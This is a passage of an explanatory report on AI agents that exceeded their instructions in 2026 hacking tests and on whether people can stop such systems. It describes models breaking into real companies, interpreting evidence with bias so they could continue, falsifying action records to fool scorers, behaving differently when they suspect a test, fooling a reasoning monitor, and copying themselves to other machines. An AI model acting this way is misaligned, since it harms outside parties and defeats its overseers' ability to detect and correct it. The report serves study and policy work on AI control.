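Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which was supposed to attack a fictional company. A real company had the same name, and Opus 4.7 attacked that company instead, gaining access to a database of live customer or business records. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

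Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site that programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before the site removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In the last run, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the organisation was real.

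Anthropic had told these models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left them connected, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic also had not said where they could look for the hidden data. It argued in July that the models had therefore reasonably mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, which made the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

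In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs, so it tested those beliefs by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs and changing the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and calls this biased reasoning.

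In these experiments, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue the attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, so clearer instructions might have stopped it. The research model's decision to stop had been the most encouraging part of the July disclosure, but it may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic restarted it.

Anthropic had also missed an incident in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic on 31 August, reported that the company's recent internal tests had found no model breaking out of Anthropic's own test environments to reach forbidden outside resources. That is reassuring about those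 environments, but the incidents had happened in tests built by an outside partner.

Anthropic had described milder forms of this behaviour in the documents it publishes with new models. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to join in price-fixing, although it had previously called the practice unethical. Anthropic considers the break-ins more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the agents responsible for these break-ins each acted alone, kept to the exercise they had been given, and did not try to hide what they had done.

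Even so, Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. It has since added such tests, and thinks other gaps probably remain. The four incidents involved four different models, so the problem is not limited to one model. The UK's AI Security Institute has also reported an incident in its testing of Mythos 5, but Anthropic had not yet assessed that incident in September.

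The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI and Anthropic. Platformer cites a study of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time.

### How serious the incidents were

By the scale of Stix and colleagues, all of these events were deviations, the mildest of the three degrees.

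| Event | Who noticed | Main harm | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face during the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Stolen private data and code; compromised servers at two companies | Deviation, the most serious here |
| Mythos 5 publishes malicious software | Anthropic, on 24 July | 15 systems affected; break-in at a security company | Deviation |
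| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with the wrong name | Anthropic, on 24 July | Access to live records | Deviation |
| Internal research model attacks an unrelated organisation | Anthropic, on 24 July | Break-in to one application | Deviation |
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems, January | Anthropic, after about seven months | Break-ins at third parties | Deviation |

Nobody has published a full estimate of what the Hugging Face attack cost, but nothing suggests it came near the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control. Hugging Face also removed the agents within days. On a literal reading of the EU's code of practice, though, OpenAI did lose control, because it could not reliably direct its models. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says its current models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

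The low harm partly reflects what the agents were looking for. They attacked a company that stores datasets to get information about a test. If the search for that information had led them to a hospital's computers, a similar attack could have done much more harm, even with agents that were no more capable and no less obedient. The scale measures what happened, but how often agents exceed their instructions is at least as important for judging how well people can direct AI.

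### How often agents exceed their instructions

The rate of six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, depends mainly on how often a model came across a real target. It is a poor measure of what a model does once it has found one. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

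That is a large improvement, though Anthropic says doubts about the set-up make it hard to know how worrying the remaining 30% is. The company also tested models on tasks they could complete only by probing or breaking out of their test environment, and on a scenario modelled on part of the attack on Hugging Face. Mythos 5 was again the most willing to leave its environment or act against outsiders. Biased reasoning has generally become rarer in Anthropic's released models. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further on a test the company had kept out of training. Developers can therefore reduce this behaviour, although Anthropic did not find a single cause for it.

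It also matters how often agents falsify the record of their actions, because people cannot correct behaviour they cannot see. Wijk and colleagues used AI to search the records of OpenAI's agents for such tampering. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in it, and about 7% falsified parts of their records, for instance by appearing to run one command while running another. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. Oddly, they showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, where they often discussed the cheating openly. These rates do not apply to agents in general, because they come only from agents that used the message board, many of which had impossible tasks.

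Rates for single agents can also mislead when agents work together. After the July attack, OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This is strong evidence that ordinary use is much safer than the July test. But in July a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and hundreds then took part in the attack. Making each agent a hundred times less likely to start an attack would not make the attacks that do start a hundred times smaller.

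The rate probably also depends on how long an agent is allowed to keep trying. OpenAI found that some agents turned to increasingly risky methods outside their limits as they used more reasoning effort, and that agents using an extremely large amount drove the July attack. Anthropic's break-ins happened in runs with at least ten hours of active work. A test that stops each agent after an hour could miss what the same agent would do after a day.

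The choice of tasks matters for the same reason. An agent that can solve its task honestly has little to gain by cheating, so a test made up of solvable tasks may reveal almost no cheating. People at work sometimes assign impossible tasks without knowing it, as OpenAI did in May when it gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files the agent could not open. OpenAI now says it is rewarding models in training for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, it will remove one of the agents' main reasons for cheating, rather than only making it harder for them to get out.

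### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested or watched, which makes all of these rates harder to interpret. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Models may behave better when they suspect a test, so tests may understate how often they misbehave. Consider a hypothetical model that never cheats when it suspects a test and cheats 10% of the time when it does not. If it were suspicious in 90% of test cases, it would cheat in only 1% of all test cases, but it could cheat up to 10% of the time in ordinary use. Anthropic says that building tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

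Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the 30% rate may overstate how often they would act this way against a real company. But Mythos 5 wrote the same thing in the original incident, when its surroundings were real. A model that often expects a test may behave better than it otherwise would when it thinks someone is examining its conduct, and more recklessly when it thinks nothing around it is real.

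Anthropic tried a new program that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or reckless behaviour. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the program too. The program caught the other incidents, and a separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably catches this sort of behaviour. The measured rates are still useful for comparing models on the same test, but they are a poor basis for saying exactly how often a model will exceed its instructions at work.

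### Bad security, obedient agents or lost direction

People who agree on the facts of the July attack disagree about what it shows. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) regards it as a security failure that OpenAI presented as a story about powerful AI. She does not think OpenAI staged the attack, but she finds that its announcement also served as an advertisement shortly before the company was expected to go public. She quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick wants the law to require incident reports and independent audits and to make companies liable for harm to others. She thinks an emergency power to shut down AI systems would address the wrong problem.

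The reports published in August, a month after Klonick wrote, strengthened her case against OpenAI. They revealed that staff had seen warning signs in May and decided in June not to stop a test in which agents were misbehaving. But her claim that someone had left the door open fits Anthropic's incidents better, since those models had an open connection, while OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown software flaws. Poor security also explains how OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them did so after recognising that it was outside their task. Casey Newton argues in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that any publicity benefit to OpenAI is unlikely to outweigh the risk of having a model that it cannot control and that might attack other companies.

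Another reading is that the agents did what their prompts implied. Newton quotes a critic who told him, "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." Some evidence supports this. OpenAI asked for hacking. Anthropic also asked for it in its tests, and in its July review it found no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. This reading fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, since the model had no instructions about where to look and became more careful when it saw signs that it lacked permission.

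The view that AI systems do what people direct them to do fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly. OpenAI has not published its exact prompt, as Forlini points out, but Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions restricted each agent to one flaw in one piece of software. Some agents later abandoned their assigned tasks to help the group, which no prompt had asked them to do. Even an agent that keeps working towards its assigned goal may not be doing what people directed, just as a builder who steals a neighbour's tiles to finish a kitchen on time is not doing what the customer asked.

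Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes the attack as evidence that developers cannot reliably direct their models. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) writes that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent one. Newton agrees that AI companies do not fully control their models, but says they are still responsible for what those models do.

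Toner is too pessimistic if she means that nobody could have prevented this attack, because OpenAI could have stopped the test in June or run the monitoring it already used elsewhere. Her view is more defensible if she means that developers do not know how to train a model to reliably stay within its instructions when it has a strong incentive to exceed them. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, similarly wrote that no laboratory has a robust solution to these problems, according to Platformer. Anthropic's newer models behave better than Mythos 5, but they still took harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs.

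Klonick's and Toner's explanations are compatible, because the July attack required both agents that tried to get out and security too weak to contain them. The disagreement matters more for the future, because security that contains today's agents may not contain more capable ones. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

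Klonick and Toner also agree that the public sees too little of how companies use AI internally. Toner says that no policy in force at the time would have required OpenAI or Hugging Face to disclose the attack. California does require developers to report loss-of-control incidents, so if she is right, how the law defines those incidents matters a great deal. Anthropic found its break-ins only because it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement, and the two victims it had reached by late July had not noticed anything. Other companies may have had similar incidents without knowing it.

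## Can people still stop an AI system that misbehaves?

People stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but not at the first attempt. OpenAI took the affected system offline and rebuilt it early that month, and agents were soon back on the internet. The shutdown ended what the agents were doing at the time, but the same behaviour returned because the models had not changed and their tasks were still impossible.

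To stop an AI system for good, someone has to notice the problem, find every running copy of the system, withdraw its permissions, cut off its computing power and undo the damage. The order can vary. For example, a company that cannot tell which of its agents are misbehaving can shut them all down and investigate afterwards, if it is willing to halt legitimate work too.

### The five steps

Noticing misbehavior is mostly up to the company that runs the system, because outsiders cannot see its records. Companies took days to months to notice the incidents of 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) points out that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that summer. In the British case, a Claude agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source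 project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. Fortunately, the maintainer, who had no part in the test, saw through the attempt and refused the code, but nobody can count on that happening.

Misbehavior is also becoming harder to notice. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving frontier model are weakening in the institute's tests, some faster than the institute had expected.

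Finding every copy is easy for a developer with a complete list of the machines its model runs on, but much harder for anyone else. Suppose that investigators have a 99% chance of finding any given copy, independent of the others. They would have about a 90% chance of finding all of ten copies. With 1,000 copies, they would miss ten on average and have about a 0.004% chance of finding them all. If the copies all hide in the same way, their chances of being found are not independent, and investigators may find nearly all of them or nearly none. An agent's work can also continue after the agent has stopped. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the agents inside Hugging Face stored information on public file-sharing sites so that a new session could continue where an old one had ended.

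Withdrawing permissions means closing accounts and replacing passwords and other credentials. Each organisation can do this only for its own systems. It can close an agent's own account in a minute, but if the agent has stolen credentials, the organisation has to replace every one that the agent might have read, which locks out the staff and programs that rely on them until they get new ones. In July the agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with each other, so cutting off the agent that found them would not have stopped the others from using them.

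Cutting off computing power is the bluntest way to stop an AI system and probably the most reliable. The owner of the machines can do it, as can the cloud company that rents them out or, as a last resort, the power company. It fails if nobody knows which machines to switch off, or if their owner is in another country and refuses. The House of Lords Library describes two proposals from the Centre for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. One would make cloud companies legally liable for escaped AI systems on their hardware, which would give them a reason to look for such systems. The other would have countries agree on off switches that work internationally.

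Repairing the damage is mainly up to the victims. They can restore a deleted database if they have a backup, but they cannot make stolen data secret again. Acting too quickly can also destroy evidence, as when OpenAI erased the agents' message board during a rebuild.

### Can an AI system copy itself?

Switching off one machine achieves little if the system has already copied itself to others. To do that, a model has to copy its parameters and the software that runs them to another computer powerful enough to use them.

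Two studies from 2025 offer conflicting evidence on whether AI models can replicate on their own. Pan and colleagues found that a fairly small open-weight model could copy itself in 70% of attempts if it already had access to a second computer. Black and colleagues tested the necessary skills separately. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries at a task, but the researchers did not ask it to combine the skills. Uuk and colleagues consider the first study weak evidence that models could replicate on their own and the second weak evidence that they could not. They still see a substantial gap between completing the separate tasks and replicating under realistic conditions, where a system would also have to acquire resources and evade detection.

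In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues closed part of that gap in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told models to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there, without human help.

| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
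| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 2026 | 33% |

The copies could make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers ended the experiment.

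The test conditions made the task easier for the models. Each target had a single, fairly easy flaw, no defences, and an expensive AI chip ready for use. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own parameters, so they copied an open-weight model instead of themselves. The percentages also leave out refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs. Most importantly for whether people can stop such systems, nobody was trying to remove the copies.

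Whether copies would outrun the people removing them depends on the same kind of sum as an epidemic:

New copies per copy = attempts before removal × chance that an attempt succeeds

The number of copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. That would take at least 17 attempts per copy at a success rate of 6%, but only two at 81%. Success rates would be far lower against well-defended computers than in these tests. Removing copies quickly limits how many attempts each one can make, so defenders can shrink an outbreak without finding every copy at once.

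There is less evidence that models would copy themselves unprompted than that they can do so when told to. The UK's AI Security Institute had found no evidence by December 2025 of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Air and colleagues cite two studies in which models did try, under more contrived conditions. In one, over half of the models tested attempted to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. In the other, models sometimes tried after learning that they would be replaced.

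Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their rules on autonomous replication while models' measured ability to do it has been rising. Anthropic's safety policy used to treat this ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the company downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from the triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. The companies may have good reasons, since a model that can copy itself onto an undefended machine is not yet a danger to the world, but the May results make the changes harder to defend than they were in 2024.

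### Four cases

How hard it is to stop a system depends heavily on where it runs and who relies on it.

| Case | Who can stop it | What is most likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model served only by its developer | The developer, for all users at once | The developer notices late or is unwilling |
| Open-weight model | Each person or company running a copy | Nobody can reach all the copies |
| Rogue deployment inside a company | The company, which owns the machines | The company does not know that it exists |
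| System on which a hospital or grid depends | The operator or the supplier | Switching it off does harm |

A model is easiest to stop when customers can reach it only through its developer's computers. The developer can then block one account, disable one ability or shut the model down for everyone. It would lose this control if someone stole the model's parameters. Until then, the main weakness is that the developer may be unwilling to act, because a shutdown costs it revenue and may drive customers to a rival. In June, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the hacking test but saw no need to.

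Anyone running a misbehaving copy of an open-weight model can close it like any other program. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Cloud companies can shut down copies on their own machines if they know about them. That leaves copies on private hardware, which need not be a large data centre. The Qwen model that reached India ran on one data-centre chip at each stop. The worrying case is therefore a copy whose owner wants it to keep doing harm or does not know it is there.

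An AI company could disconnect the machines running a rogue deployment inside it within hours, but it would first have to know about the deployment, and its security tools may run on the same systems that the agents have entered. The safest response is to isolate the whole cluster and rebuild it from backups older than the intrusion, which requires knowing when the intrusion began. The Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, and concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

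The UK's AI Security Institute responded thoroughly to its own incident by pausing its riskiest hacking tests, tightening its controls on internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran. It could resume most of its work only around the start of October, about two months after it had reported the incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A company racing its competitors would lose much more from a two-month pause and would be tempted to settle for a narrower fix.

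In the fourth case, the off switch may work perfectly, but using it could do more harm than leaving the system on. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to check drug doses, and a fault makes it cause two dangerous errors a day. If the staff have lost the habit of checking doses themselves and would make ten such errors a day without it, the hospital does better to leave the system running while engineers look for the problem. That would be a bad decision if the fault were about to get much worse, and the hospital may not know whether it is.

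The first and fourth cases can also be the same case. If thousands of hospitals and businesses use one developer's model, the developer can stop every copy at once, so it cannot stop the model over one dangerous use without deciding what happens to everyone else. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this as a concern about business continuity. A hospital can protect itself by keeping staff in practice at working without the model or having a second system ready. An earlier version of the same model is a cheaper backup, but it may have the same fault.

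### Preparing for an emergency

In 2025 the British government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how governments and companies should respond to a loss of control. The resulting report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found gaps at every stage. Experts do not agree on which warning signs matter. Detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate an incident, and no clear thresholds exist for starting an emergency response. Ordinary security measures such as firewalls are essential but may not contain an advanced system, especially one that has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

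Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, escalation procedures that companies rehearse, protection for whistleblowers, and containment measures that people can use quickly and adapt to the situation. They also want governments to track computing resources and consider making companies report incidents. The events of the following summer supported these proposals, since OpenAI did not know at first that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own.

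Governments would probably face the same confusion on a larger scale. In one of the exercises in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because that would shape the international response. A government that mistook escaped agents for a foreign army's hackers might retaliate against a country that had done nothing. Some governments have begun to plan. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

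### Last resorts

In another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what could be done if every earlier step had failed. He assumes an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He examines three responses the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

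The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The United States would need roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of its mainland, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The pulse might still fail to damage its target, because buildings shield the equipment inside them, and large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. It would be more likely to wreck power grids, which people would need in order to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

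Shutting down the internet would deny the AI a way to spread and coordinate its copies. It would also disrupt payments, public safety and the control systems of factories and utilities, and leave the people hunting for the AI without the internet. Vermeer doubts that a shutdown would fully work. The network has no central switch, many of the companies that carry its main traffic are outside the United States, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. The US government might find it easier to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the country. But stored copies of the addresses would keep most of the internet working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

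The third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. These tools would do less collateral damage than nuclear weapons, but nobody has built them, they might not defeat a sophisticated AI, and they could also get out of control.

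Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, so preventing this situation is paramount. His conclusion is convincing for that scenario, which is close to the worst imaginable, but we can infer little from it about an AI system confined to one company or region. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better wherever people can identify specific targets. How well an off switch works therefore depends a great deal on how early people use it.

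### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their own systems. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts, and to report serious incidents within 15 days.

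After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, up to a full shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's parameters and records, which should prevent the kind of loss that occurred when OpenAI rebuilt its system.

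Supporters argue that the government has to improvise. Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says that when Commerce Department officials wanted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 switched off because of their hacking abilities, they had to rely on a poorly suited export law. If so, the government can already get a model switched off, and the bill would mainly add a clear procedure and a duty to keep the switch working.

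*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, compares the proposed act to a chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government read them. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit the government's access. The article argues that attackers would likewise target a compulsory off switch and could use it to disable banks or power grids that rely on AI. It adds that foreign governments might avoid American AI if Washington could turn it off.

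The comparison is only partly fair. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can already switch it off, so an attacker who got deep enough into the company could too. The bill would create a new weakness mainly where it led companies to add remote switches to systems that run on customers' premises. The worry about dependence is stronger. The bill tells the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and suggests moving operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model before a full shutdown, but a hospital can only move to a backup if it has already set one up.

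The bill's definitions leave larger gaps. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws). CyberScoop's article objects that this excludes the incidents that prompted the bill. That is probably right, although a lawyer could argue that an agent breaking into another company's servers is no longer part of the test. The bill also covers only companies that offer a model to others online and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The rules may therefore not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, or to one whose developer only publishes the parameters. Of the four cases, the bill deals best with the model served by its developer, which was already the easiest to stop.

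It would also depend on companies to carry out the orders, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes. A capable model might resist, too. Semafor reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. One of the bill's supporters, quoted by Lieu's office, says that models' attempts to copy themselves and disable oversight took place in controlled tests. In August, Lieu said he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. If it does not, the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

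### "We can always unplug it"

People can mostly still stop the kinds of AI systems that have caused trouble so far. None of the known incidents of 2026 involved an AI system that people were shown to have persistently tried and failed to shut down. The agents ran on computers owned by identifiable companies, and when those companies decided to stop them, they did. Hugging Face, for example, was able to remove hundreds of agents within days, which is evidence against the claim that today's AI is already unstoppable.

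But people may not switch a system off in time. In most of the incidents, the delay came before anyone tried to stop the agents. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies tightened security quickly after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If a company switches off a system a week after it has stolen data or hurt people, the company regains control but does not undo the harm.

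Saying that "we" can unplug an AI system also leaves unclear who would do it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot unplug a stranger's copy, and the stranger may not want to. A hospital or power grid may depend on a system so heavily that unplugging it would cause serious harm. These difficulties remain even though AI needs electricity and human labour.

The reply would become much weaker if AI systems could copy themselves onto well-defended computers and pay for or steal enough computing power to keep running. The tests of May 2026 fall well short of showing that they can, but the jump from 6% to 81% in nine months is a reason to repeat the tests often and against harder targets. Cheaper hardware would also weaken the reply, since a strong model that runs on an ordinary office computer could go unnoticed in far more places than one that needs a data centre.

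People can also prepare so that they can stop a misbehaving AI system more reliably. Companies can monitor agents as they work and give someone on duty the authority to stop a test without asking permission. Cloud providers can agree in advance whom to call at an AI company at night. Hospitals and grid operators can switch off their AI systems for a few hours at a quiet time, with staff standing by, to find out what stops working.

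## How far AI has been connected to power, finance, computing and defence

A misbehaving AI system is much harder to switch off once people depend on it, so it matters how deeply organisations have built AI into the systems that keep a society running. The infrastructure view predicts that organisations will keep giving AI more access to these systems and more permissions within them. The evidence up to December 2026 supports this prediction much better for some sectors than for others.

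Part of the difficulty is that "AI" can mean two kinds of software. Engineers have long used prediction and control programs in critical infrastructure, each of which does one job, such as estimating when a pump will wear out. General-purpose models, and the agents built on them, are much newer and can attempt almost any task described in words. A headline about AI in the power grid could refer to either kind. Both can do great harm, but an agent might also search for passwords when it finds that its task is impossible, which the older programs do not do.

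### Electricity and water

The most detailed official guidance on AI in physical infrastructure is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as generators, dams and wastewater plants.

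According to CISA, the AI closest to the machinery is usually of an older, narrow kind. Some controllers on individual machines run small predictive models that detect faults, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. In control rooms, similar models look for early signs of trouble and alert operators or recommend what to do. Language models and agents are typically used in the company's offices, sometimes on data exported from the control system. CISA was describing typical and potential uses, and did not count how many companies had installed each kind.

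*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists machine-learning techniques that grid operators use or could use, for instance to improve real-time decisions, manage demand and maintain equipment. ERCOT manages power for more than 27 million customers, so bad advice from such software could matter a good deal. Researchers have also tried language models for control-room decisions, and NREL, a US government energy laboratory, presented its report on this as the first research of its kind. This research is on helping operators decide, which gives a model far less control than running a grid would.

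CISA recommends several barriers between AI and machinery. In the simplest, the control network sends readings to the AI system, which has no standing connection back, so a model that is wrong about a turbine cannot directly change its speed. Where AI acts on equipment, CISA wants companies to limit its control unless a person is involved, set thresholds at which someone steps in, and keep the ability to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

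One of CISA's examples shows why it matters whether a model advises or acts. A fictional company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The main risk CISA lists is that the company replaces equipment too early, which wastes money but does not cause a blackout. The model could also miss a failure, but that would leave the company no worse off than before unless its engineers had stopped making their own checks because they trusted the model.

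This advice is not legally binding, and companies could depart from it unintentionally. Suppliers now sell control equipment with AI built in, some of which may need an internet connection to work. A water company could therefore connect AI to its pumps by replacing an old controller, without any manager deciding to adopt AI. CISA advises buyers to ask suppliers for a list of the software components in each product, and to specify in the contract when the operator can turn off the AI features.

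Water companies received the same guidance within a day. WaterISAC, the sector's security information service, added in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) that attackers are increasingly targeting industrial control systems. Human attackers are probably still a more pressing danger to water supplies than an AI system that exceeds its instructions.

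By May 2026, official descriptions of agents had become more striking. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, opens by stating that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". That description would also cover an agent that answers a power company's email but cannot affect the power supply. The statement gives no count of agents that can, so it does not directly support the infrastructure view.

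The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. In one of their examples, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates, because they require a restart, and so leave the system open to attack. Organisations that follow the advice will not put such an agent in charge of a substation, but the agencies presumably gave it because some organisations were tempted to use agents for riskier tasks or give them broader access.

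### Finance and the flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial firms let software act alone long before AI agents existed. A trading program sends orders to an exchange without anyone approving each one, because a person would be far too slow. Two accidents involving fairly simple programs that could not form plans are a good guide to how much harm speed and interconnection can do without advanced AI.

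Staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the first accident and reported their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of those findings.

Markets were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. In the afternoon a mutual fund group decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of American shares and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The group used a program set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it was selling.

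This rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. Trading volume rose, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts, and the program responded by selling faster. If volume doubled from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program would increase its sales from 4,500 a minute to 9,000, even if no new buyers had appeared. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same group had taken more than five hours to sell that many, using people as well as programs that took price and time into account.

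| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
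| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares trade for a penny, others for $100,000 |
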